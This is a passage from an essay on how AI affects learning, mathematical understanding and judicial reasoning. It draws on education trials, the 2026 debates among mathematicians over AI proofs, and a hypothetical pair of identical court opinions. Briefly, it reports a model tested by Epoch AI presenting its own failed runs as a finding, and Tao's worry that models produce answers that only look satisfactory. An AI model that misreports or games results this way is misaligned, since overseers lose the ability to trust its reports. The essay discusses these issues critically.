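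Middlebury's students couldn't leave early, so the trial couldn't show what people do when AI lets them finish in half the time. Two very large studies of ordinary schoolwork do show this. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million exercises on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students could paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but at the time it was much harder to get help with a problem that involved moving points on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students, 9% among middle-school students, and not at all among ten-year-olds. On separate placement tests, a similar gap in answering times appeared only when students were unsupervised. On supervised tests, the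 odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would take a student from a 60% chance of being right to about 53%. The margin of error is wide, from almost no fall to a fall of more than 40%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The other study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and compared those who had taken up AI with those who hadn't yet. Homework scores rose by 18%, and homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework very quickly and got very high marks for it. Those who took as long as pupils without AI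 lost little (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). The pupils chose when to start using AI and reported it themselves. A pupil losing interest in school might start using AI to copy homework for that reason, and her exam results would have fallen anyway.

### How firm the evidence is

Walker and colleagues provide the best overall check. By the end of June 2026 their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 were strong enough to show cause and effect. Of the 868 papers they considered for the November update, 201 were randomised trials or comparable designs, 97 reached a human reviewer, and 32 passed. Most papers in the repository are preprints. A language model did the first sorting, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

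They conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand something than those who use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of mathematics lessons with an AI tutor raised the scores of 1,423 pupils by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among nearly 7,000 American middle-school pupils, an AI tutor slowed practice and produced no overall gain on a later test. In another trial, contrary to the Turkish result, American college students who got the answer and an explanation at once learned more than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first. Most of the new studies of students took place in universities, and none shows whether gains or losses last for years.

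*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled trials measure whether people gain new abilities, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' records cover millions of people but mostly show them using abilities they already have. Data from ALEKS and the Chinese exams fill part of this gap, but they provide weaker evidence about causes.

Together, the studies give good evidence that doing intellectual work builds ability, and that people who have AI do the work for them usually build less of it. They don't show that AI is bad for learning. A pupil who argues with a chatbot about 1914 for an hour may learn more than one who copies sentences from a textbook.

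People can lose skills as well as fail to gain them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In the months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, but the doctors were experienced and the drop came within months.

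### If nobody needs the capacity

All these experiments test what people can do after AI is taken away. A pupil who expects always to have it can fairly ask why that matters. Schools once taught children to work out square roots by hand, and few people regretted it when calculators ended the practice. If writing essays is like working out square roots, the experiments have measured the loss of a skill nobody will need. Defenders of the student's own work have three replies.

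The most practical reason for students to do their own work is that people need the skill themselves to judge what AI produces. Shen and Tamkin make this argument about programming, where someone has to check code before a hospital or a bank relies on it. In their trial, the people who had used AI were weakest at finding errors. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which students who already understood a programming problem asked the AI specific, planned questions and did better. The others asked vague questions and followed the AI down unproductive paths. When a model tested by Epoch AI presented its own failed runs as a finding, someone had to know enough about experiments to see what had gone wrong.

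Critics can accept this reply and still deny that it justifies teaching everyone. A country needs some people who can check bridge designs, but it doesn't need every pupil to learn how. Checking may also be a separate skill, since good editors often can't write novels. Tankelevitch and colleagues raise the possibility that knowing what to delegate is a new kind of expertise, and that long experience can make experts miss unfamiliar approaches. The critics' strongest objection is that the reply depends on AI making mistakes that people can catch. In mathematics, software already checks some proofs more reliably than any person could. In the equal-output case, the pupil would have nothing to catch, and this reason for teaching her would disappear. For now, AI still needs supervision, so the reason is strong, at least for people who will sign off on its work.

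A different reply is that understanding is part of a good life, whether or not it is useful. On this view, a person who understands how a murder in Sarajevo led to millions of deaths within four years has something worth having, even if she never uses it. Unlike an essay, that understanding can't be produced for her by someone else. A pupil who hands in a machine's account of 1914 still doesn't understand 1914. The output-oriented argument about essays therefore can't extend to understanding, because no artifact can replace it.

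But this reply only defends understanding. If a pupil could understand 1914 equally well by questioning an AI tutor, it would give her no reason to write an essay, and the Middlebury students seem to have learned slightly more while writing less. It also leaves open which things a good life requires people to understand. Plenty of people live well without knowing anything about the July crisis, and a critic who thinks that a good life is whatever a person wants on reflection will ask why a bored fifteen-year-old should have to study it. A defender can answer that she can't yet know what she would want, since hardly anyone finds out whether they care for history without first doing some. That seems right, but it supports a broad introduction to many subjects more than it supports years of essays in any of them.

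The last reply is that education forms a person and not only a worker. Barrett thinks the doubts about universities come less from AI than from uncertainty over whether they exist "to sort and qualify, or to form and transform", and points out that Buddhist monks don't meditate for years to improve their CVs. Richardson and colleagues say that by working on hard problems, people learn to bear not knowing, to avoid settling on an answer too early and to answer to others who object, and in time become a particular kind of scientist or artist. The people who gave up on fractions once they no longer had AI might be a small sign of what happens without this practice, though the evidence is weak because the second experiment found no reliable overall difference.

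Psychologists have long doubted that hard study has such general effects. Teachers of Latin and geometry used to say that their subjects trained the mind as a whole. In 1924 Edward Thorndike tested more than 8,000 American high-school pupils at the start and end of a year and found that the subjects they took made little difference to how much their general reasoning improved. If geometry doesn't make people better at reasoning about other things, it's hard to be confident that history essays make them more patient or honest. People also form their characters by playing in a band, looking after a younger brother or running a project with a team of AI agents. And a school that sets out to form its students' characters has to decide what kind of people they should become, a decision parents may not want to leave to the school.

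Still, this reply holds up better than the others in a world that doesn't need the skill. A citizen who has to decide whether to support a war, or a mother who has to explain it to her children, can't hand over all of the deciding or explaining and still be the one who does it. Writing an argument for a reader who may disagree is direct practice for both, so its benefit doesn't depend on the kind of transfer Thorndike failed to find. But the reply lacks evidence, because nobody has followed pupils who wrote their own essays and pupils who didn't for long enough to see what kind of adults they became.

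### What schools and universities protect

Universities have mostly begun by changing how they check what students have learned. Some teachers have turned to oral exams, and others have brought back handwritten exams in supervised rooms. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that sales of blue books, the thin booklets in which American students write exam answers, had risen by about 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Handwritten exams give students practice only in hurried writing. In an hour, students have no time to write a draft, realize they no longer believe it and start again, and according to Emig much of the learning happens in that process.

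*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study of university assessments, recommended in-person exams for courses that mainly test factual knowledge. For unsupervised work, it advised teachers to assume that students would use AI and to design the task around that. A good mark on such a task shows that a student can get a good result with AI, which employers may want to know, but not that she could have written any of it without AI.

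Supervised exams might protect learning as well as the evidence of it, if students who know that an exam is coming have a reason to do the work. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to read and write to get them. Supervised exams could make that necessary again. A study of competitive programming offers some support. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) traces 10,419 users of a practice site that doesn't enforce restrictions on AI. Users whose records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests. But the Chinese pupils also faced closed-book entrance exams that would decide which school or university they went to, and most of the AI users among them still seem to have outsourced their homework. Some probably didn't realise how much this was harming their learning. At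 Middlebury, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by about 25 points, more than six times the actual effect.

Other responses, such as Socratic chatbots, focus on the learning itself. Rogers describes an assistant for investment decisions that made people write out their own reasons before it commented on them. They found this burdensome but valued the effort. A student can open an ordinary chatbot instead, so a tutor that works this way helps mainly those who already want to learn.

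Some school districts have gone further. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the United States, announced limits on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These limits mainly protect the formative function, by having pupils practise for themselves while they are learning to read, write and calculate. They also rule out some uses that seem to help, such as the tutoring in Sierra Leone, and districts have little control over AI use at home, where pupils do their homework. On the ALEKS platform, study time fell least among the ages that New York's ban covers and most among the high-school students it leaves out. In the Chinese study, however,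 junior students were among those who lost most.

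## Understanding: mathematics after AI proofs

Many research mathematicians now make a claim about theorems similar to the one about school essays, that nobody can understand the causes of the First World War for a pupil. Their case is harder to make than the pupil's because her teacher never needed the essay, whereas physicists, engineers and other mathematicians use theorems, and universities have long hired people to prove new ones. If machines supply the theorems, mathematicians have to explain what else their work was for.

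Mathematics also comes closer than any other subject to a real case of equal output, because a proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, the mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) imagine two identical papers, one by a person who used no AI and one entirely by AI, and ask why anyone should care which is which. In late September 2026, a journal asked one of the mathematicians for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had produced all of it. He was uneasy, and felt that the paper ought to meet different standards from one written unaided a year earlier. He didn't feel deceived, because a note at the end disclosed some help from AI. He has nothing against AI in research, and worries about plagiarism or mistakes didn't explain his reaction.

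Hadari and Koberda trace the unease to readers' old presumption that whoever wrote a proof had engaged with its ideas. They add that this presumption was never quite reliable. Some people publish mechanical calculations without thinking much about what they mean, and someone could study an AI-written proof until they understood it thoroughly. A defence of human mathematics therefore has to be about the understanding or the activity, since the paper may be the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

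### What AI proved in 2026

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, describes an early test called First Proof. The project gave ten research problems to four AI systems that were publicly available in late May. The contributors knew the solutions but had never put them online. For seven of the ten, expert referees passed a solution from at least one system, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. OpenAI also announced solutions to ten open problems, including one about Ramsey numbers, which measure how big a network must be before a certain pattern is unavoidable. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

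In early September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about seventeen million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Results like these make up djbinder's count of 32 famous problems solved in six months.

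Hadari and Koberda ask what mathematicians would gain if a trusted program certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They could publicly justify accepting the hypothesis by saying that the program had checked every step, but running the program would not enable them to explain why the argument works.

### What Thurston thought mathematics was for

The idea that mathematicians seek more than theorems is older than AI. William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave its classic statement in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. In a passage that Tao quotes, he says mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

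Thurston showed what understanding adds to a definition by listing ways to think about the derivative in calculus. The derivative is how fast something changes, the slope of a line that touches a curve, a rule for turning one formula into another, and what you see when you magnify a curve more and more. Students who know only the formal definition can check each step of a proof about derivatives, but will have little idea what to try when they get stuck.

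In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases and prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought that few of them really doubted the result, and that they were unhappy because they wanted to understand why it was true.

Thurston's essay describes how, as a young man, he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other people were leaving the field because they had heard he was cleaning it out. He didn't think the subject was exhausted, but his papers did little to help others enter it. When he moved on to a different part of geometry, he worked much harder at explaining the background and helping others to think as he did. So a very fast problem-solver can drive others out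 of a field even when he is human and everything he proves is correct.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) wants the profession to officially adopt Thurston's view. Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn who opposes the use of generative AI on environmental and ethical grounds, would redefine a mathematician as someone who strives to understand how people understand mathematics. But Thurston's thesis is about the purpose of mathematics, and it doesn't imply that people have to find the proofs. A machine's proof that taught geometers to think more clearly would succeed by Thurston's measure.

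### From open problem to textbook

Tao first gave his essay as a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He asks readers to suppose, whether or not they believe it or want it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics reasonably well, and then to say what mathematicians are trying to achieve. His partial list includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training students, sustaining a community and making things of lasting beauty. Until now, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem had to invent a technique, which drew in other people, and then students learned it and somebody wrote the textbook. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for solving problems, and progress on the other goals would usually follow.

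Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tao expects AI to make this happen to problem-solving, partly because AI models are good at producing answers that look satisfactory, and so at doing well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also have commercial reasons to pursue results that make headlines.

He then tries to write down what mathematicians want from solving problems. "Solve as many as possible" won't do, because people would send in wrong solutions, as they already do by email with supposed proofs of famous conjectures. Adding "and check them" leaves proofs that are correct but that nobody understands. By the time he has repaired the goal four times, it has become a path of five stages:

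1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone, or a program such as Lean, verifies it.
3. Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. The community digests it, accepts it and begins to use its ideas.
5. Mathematicians work it into the standard theory, with the best proof in place of the first one, so that students can learn it.

AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest, so Tao fears "proof indigestion", with unread proofs piling up at every later stage. When he wrote, the database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, some from people who said they weren't qualified to check them. Tao would give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former mathematician David Bessis (2026) shows how poorly the old incentives reward that work. Just after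 leaving academia, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would write up the proof, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's reason to do so.

Tao also thinks a proof can be too well written. People usually leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a student he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, writing frustrated notes in the margins, and eventually learned how Bourgain thought. A proof that AI has polished until every step looks equally easy may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao's view rests on his own experience, not an experiment, but it agrees with Robert Bjork's findings about desirable difficulties.

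Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This makes better sense as a rule about what mathematicians should count as a contribution to their subject than as a claim about truth. The Riemann hypothesis is just as true if nobody can explain the seventeen million lines, and someone who needs the theorem to analyse an algorithm can use it at once. The rule is less strict than it sounds. People can explain how Appel and Haken reduced the four-colour problem to a list of cases, although nobody wants to check the cases by hand. Authors who had a model find their proof would fully satisfy the rule if they then studied the proof until they could answer any question about it.

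### Two declarations

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the Navier–Stokes result. In June 2026 a working group that grew out of a conference at Leiden University published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), with 23 recommendations. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,000 people had signed it by 19 September, according to *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026).

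Many of the group's worries would no longer apply if AI and human output were equal. These include plausible but wrong AI proofs, models that reuse people's ideas without citing them, companies that train on papers under licences written without AI in mind, and the possibility that researchers without the best tools will lose out in hiring. Two would remain. The group holds that mathematics produces "not only a body of results, but also understanding, clarity, and judgment", and fears that the field may permanently lose some of its understanding as it automates. It also fears that researchers will drift towards questions that suit AI. It suggests that professional organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any proof that AI finds.

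The group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. Responsibility is easy to defend, since an author can always decline to publish. Credit is harder to defend when a proof came from a single prompt, as it was with the analyst's report. The group says that AI obscures the collective human labour behind a result, which is a good reason to credit the earlier mathematicians whose work the model drew on, but not much of a reason to credit the person who typed the prompt.

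On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Peter Scholze and Pierre Deligne, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Scientific American). The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. This no longer holds when solutions arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, often without a proper write-up. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground", which is roughly what happened to foliations.

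The medallists then go beyond mathematics and describe "a general threat to intellectual work". They say that in many fields, years of training have served to develop understanding and the ability to ask new questions, as well as to produce an answer. AI can now produce the answer directly, which separates that goal from the other two. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this second-order decoupling, and student essays are a good example. But the medallists support the general claim only by analogy with their own field, and the analogy is weaker where people mainly wanted the answer. People want a bridge inspector's report mostly because they want the bridge to stay up. If AI writes better reports and fewer bridges fall down, the inspectors' lost understanding is a drawback, but few people would call that outcome a misalignment.

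### Replies to the medallists

More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September, but Gowers didn't. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports the letter. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them is a cube. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are all 6. He found by experiment that the same thing happens with higher powers. If you start with *n*th powers and keep taking differences, you always reach a row of one repeated number, 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*. He didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers later reached the subject, he understood it much better because he had played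 with it himself.

Gowers refused to sign because the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. He had described this range of temperaments in an essay a quarter of a century earlier, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that theirs was the wrong one. He agrees that there is a crisis and says he isn't joining an opposing camp. He has also lost something himself, because his group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove them without the group's insights.

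His objection shows that the letter leaves out some losses. Someone who loved solving hard problems doesn't get that back when a colleague clearly explains a machine's solution. Their position is closer to Lee Sedol's than to Thurston's, and Bradford's theory of achievement describes their loss better than Thurston's theory of understanding.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. His reply appears in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but departments count papers, journals compete for results, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for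 producing it efficiently. That is a fair criticism of the institutions, and it raises the suspicion that mathematicians began to put understanding above results only when machines could produce the results. Thurston's essay is the best answer to that suspicion, because he wrote it three decades before mathematicians had anything to gain from the argument.

In the other reply, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but doesn't think AI threatens it. What counts as understanding has changed before, as when mathematicians accepted symbolic calculation and then computer-assisted proofs. Understanding is also selective, since everyone uses theorems they have never fully understood, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. On this view, using a machine-checked proof that nobody has read is only a further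 step. Nguyen compares difficult theorems to the problem of finding longitude at sea, which once occupied brilliant people and which nobody misses now that satellite receivers solve it.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians rely on results they don't understand, but usually someone else does understand them and could be asked. A theorem that nobody can explain is new, or at least much rarer. The longitude problem was also one that people wanted solved for a practical purpose. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and hardly any of them cared why the method worked. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is similar depends on why a person wants it solved.

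Tyler Cowen, an economist who expects that AI will one day write better columns than his own, has more sympathy with the medallists. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry their discipline's ways of thinking in their heads once anyone can get the answer from a machine. But he objects to the medallists' claim that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. He argues that nothing stops mathematicians from giving jobs and status to those who explain theorems that AI has proved. He also expects that someone will find ways for AI to produce and teach understanding, and advises patience. His suggestion about rewarding explanation is very close to Tao's own, but AI that could teach understanding would undercut it, because a profession that turned to explaining would need people to stay better at it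 than machines.

### Why keep human mathematicians?

Some defenders of human mathematics argue that the world will still need people who can do it. Po-Shen Loh bases his argument on the observation that no species has ever let a vastly less capable one decide its future. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who could think of only one good example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, a baby and its mother. Loh concludes that people shouldn't trust advanced AI to look after them, and that every profession should publicly commit itself to helping humanity flourish. Any industry that did so, he argues, would soon have more necessary jobs than people to fill them, and the shortage would force AI to slow down. This depends heavily on the commitment, because a company that didn't care whether people stayed in charge could leave the jobs unfilled and carry on.

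Other versions of the argument require less of industry. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation about the future of the profession, Koberda holds that people must keep enough deep knowledge to understand and evaluate what machines do. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes mathematicians and other numerate people throughout government and industry as a defence in depth against blindly deferring to automated results.

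A second practical reason is that someone has to make sense of what AI finds. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to interpret and connect AI-generated results, repair and formalise the existing literature, and invent new forms of exposition. They think this will move the profession away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records.

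In *Navigating the AI Crisis*, a guide for students, Tarik Aougab (2026) of Haverford College defends mathematics without appealing to anyone's needs. He compares it to dancing, music and cooking, which nobody had to decide were worth doing. They grew up with people because they brought joy and helped people to know their surroundings and one another. He argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so machines could no more do all of it than they could do all the dancing. He thinks it could happen, however, that almost nobody gets to do mathematics for a living. For him the profession is only a proxy for what matters, which is that people have time to think about mathematics and make it their own. He says that its end might not be so bad if a universal basic income gave them that time.

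Braverman thinks mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Most true theorems have no practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them. Now that AI can produce proofs easily, deciding which questions are worth asking has become a central part of the job. Braverman defends mathematicians who value proofs less than they used to against the charge of unfairly changing their standards, comparing them to a jeweller who marks down gold once someone learns to make it from lead. AI can help to explore and evaluate the options, but it can't decide what matters to people. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, agrees that machines will change what mathematics is, but wants mathematicians to renegotiate it with society as well as among themselves.

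Hadari and Koberda argue for "intergenerational epistemic stewardship", which would justify sustaining human mathematical traditions for later generations, along with people's chances to take part in them, even if progress no longer depended on human beings. A worry raised by Koberda and Kontorovich strengthens this argument. If universities closed their mathematics departments over a few decades, the chain of people who learned from other people might break, and rebuilding it could be impossible. Libraries would still hold the theorems, but future people would have lost the choice of joining the tradition.

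### If AI explains better too

In mid-2026, Tao found that AI's explanations were almost flawless in grammar but often dwelt on trivial steps and hurried through the new ideas. AI may overcome these faults, and Koberda and Kontorovich assume for the sake of argument that it will. Their "Solved Axiom" says that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and AI can solve together, and they extend it to an AI that explains, teaches and chooses research questions better than anyone. Neither believes this is true today.

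Under that assumption, the interpreter's job largely disappears. Someone who wants to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can ask the machine, which will be clearer and more patient than any professor. People would still have to do the understanding. Kontorovich argues that theorems stored in a data centre and understood by nobody are worth nothing, much as it would be pointless to generate moving stories that nobody read. Koberda is more careful, since an AI could use an unread theorem to develop technology that helped people. The theorem would then have instrumental value even though nobody had understood it, so the claim that mathematics has value only in human minds is more plausible for its final value than for its value of every kind.

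If understanding is the aim and AI explains best, the remaining reason for people to solve problems themselves is that solving them produces a kind of understanding that listening doesn't. The young Gowers is an example, and the experiments on learning give the idea moderate support. But what Gowers rediscovered was already well known. He needed a problem he couldn't yet solve, even if others had solved it, and an AI could supply such problems without giving the answers. So this argument supports learning mathematics by solving problems, even at a very high level, but doesn't require anyone to work on open questions.

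The argument from control holds up better. A good explanation is only as trustworthy as whoever gives it, and people who can't judge a mathematical argument themselves have to trust the machine. Even when Lean has checked a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, which is part of what the certifiers of the Riemann proof did. The argument gives a government good reason to want people who understand statistics, algorithms and formal verification, but it is hard to see why staying in charge of AI would require anyone to know much about foliations.

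When students ask what happens if AI explains better too, Aougab answers that AI, by definition, can't be better at human beings talking to one another. That is true, but it only settles the question for people who value the conversation itself. Students who went to a seminar because it was the best way to understand a theorem may stop going. And as Aougab's remark about a basic income suggests, the argument supports giving people time for mathematics more directly than it supports mathematics departments.

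Braverman's argument also still holds, since even a perfect explainer wouldn't settle which questions people care about. It is less clear that settling this takes thousands of people who prove theorems, since judging and making may be separate skills. Braverman thinks a community is a credible judge only if plenty of its members are actively doing the work. This is plausible, since people who have never been stuck on a problem may not see what is beautiful about its solution. Braverman answers the complaint that society is wasting its money by saying that American academic research mathematics employs only about 8,000 people.

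The argument from stewardship doesn't depend on human beings being good at anything, so no advance in AI weakens it. It resembles Lederman's grief for the dialects of Val Camonica and faces the same difficulty: a tradition survives only if some young people give it years of their lives, and they may not want to. The argument justifies preserving the opportunity for those who want to continue the tradition, but it doesn't show that any particular young person ought to.

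Kontorovich expects that enough people will want to understand mathematics. He assumes that people capable of long, deep thought generally have richer lives, that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop that ability, and that most people want to learn it from other people. He concludes that students will pay to study with human experts, and universities will hire them, even if all outside research funding ends. His main evidence for the last assumption is that children hated lessons on Zoom during the pandemic, but their teachers were human. Koberda isn't convinced. He asks why people would choose mathematics, with all its frustrations, over some other way of developing their minds. He also suggests that an AI might become such good company that even reluctant students would feel better understood by it than by most people they knew. The English pupils who preferred a chatbot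 to taking notes, though they learned less from it, offer slight support for Koberda's view. Kontorovich's argument shows at most that there would be a demand for teachers who understand mathematics deeply, and those teachers might never need to discover any.

### What a doctorate should show

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has pressed the profession to change its institutions instead of defending them. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), based on a talk at an OpenAI summit, tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway, though he stresses that it is not a prediction. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) gives the hopeful version. In it, he gives the profession two aims, to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians, and observes that it has pursued both mainly by proving theorems.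 He argues that proving theorems can't have been the real goal, because a computer could derive theorems from the axioms forever, or list every possible conjecture in alphabetical order, and nobody would care.

A doctoral thesis normally has a main theorem, which has both added something to mathematics and shown that the student had become a mathematician. Litt's case for reform rests on separating these two aims. It doesn't assume that AI will be superhuman, only that people can increasingly produce mathematical text without understanding it. He also warns against retreating to whatever AI does badly this year, such as asking good questions or building theories, because universities change much more slowly than models do.

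Koberda and Kontorovich describe how such a doctorate could work. Training would change little, because learning difficult mathematics still takes years, but students would have to explain their mathematics aloud and answer questions from experts. A written thesis used to be almost perfect evidence that the student had done the work, but in a solved world anyone could get one instantly. Kontorovich says that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years, and that three to five minutes of a job talk are enough to find out that a candidate hasn't done so. Etingof and Gerovitch also want graduate schools and hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and Tao's rule about giving an expert-level talk applies the same test to published papers.

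Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour would see this questioning as repairing the evidentiary function, but it can also help students learn. Kontorovich notices that students who have copied an argument from AI arrive at their weekly meeting unable to answer basic questions about it, and a student who expects such questions has a reason to think them through beforehand. However, Koberda points out that oral tests can reward eloquent native speakers, and neither Koberda nor Kontorovich has a good remedy. Kontorovich trusts that departments that hire for charm or accent will fall behind those that hire for knowledge, but that would do little for the candidates they rejected in the meantime.

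They are less clear about the thesis problem. Kontorovich compares AI to a forklift, which people should use to load a truck but not to lift weights at the gym. He treats homework as exercise and new mathematics for a thesis as loading the truck, so a student could let AI find her main theorem and then learn to explain it. But in the old doctorate she would have spent about two years on a problem that nobody could solve for her. Koberda thinks people develop independent judgment mainly by persisting with problems after many failed attempts, and he doesn't know of another way. If so, the thesis problem is at least partly exercise, and a student who wants that experience will have to refuse help that her competitors for the same jobs accept.

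## Judgment: legal reasoning and writing

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that a judicial opinion, unlike a mathematical proof, gets part of its authority from how the judge reached the decision. They note that Srinivasa Ramanujan's correct formulas are still correct even though he credited a family goddess with inspiring his work. A judge who admitted that a divine message had told her which side should win, however, would be in trouble no matter how well she had written up her reasons.

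### Two identical judgments

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $1,800 deposit because her wheelchair has scored the wooden floor. The lease lets him charge for damage but not for fair wear and tear, and a judge has to decide which the marks are. Judge Harlow studies the file, spends two days writing an opinion and finds for the landlord. Now suppose the case had gone to Judge Pym, who uploads the file to an AI model and signs the opinion it writes, which matches Harlow's word for word.

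If an opinion serves only to give the right result and state a rule for later cases, the tenant has lost nothing by getting Pym. She can appeal on the same grounds, and later judges can rely on the same text.

An opinion is also supposed to show that the judge considered both sides. Both versions contain the sentence "I have considered the tenant's photographs", which is true in Harlow's and false in Pym's. Judgments contain many sentences like this, so two judgments with identical wording can differ in accuracy, and the tenant can't tell from reading hers whether those sentences are true.

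Writing may also discipline a judge's reasoning. Roger Traynor, a California judge, wrote in 1957 that he had found no better test of a solution than putting it into writing, which he called "thinking at its hardest". Judges sometimes abandon a decision because the opinion "will not write". Harlow might have first favoured the tenant, then found that the argument failed when she tried to write it down. Pym had no such check, though here it would not have changed the result.

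Finally, the person who issues an opinion has to answer for it. *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis on AI and democracy, argues that the reasons behind a binding decision need an identifiable person who must defend, revise or withdraw them, even if they are perfectly accurate. Pym signed, so he is as legally responsible as Harlow, but he couldn't defend the opinion without first doing the work he skipped.

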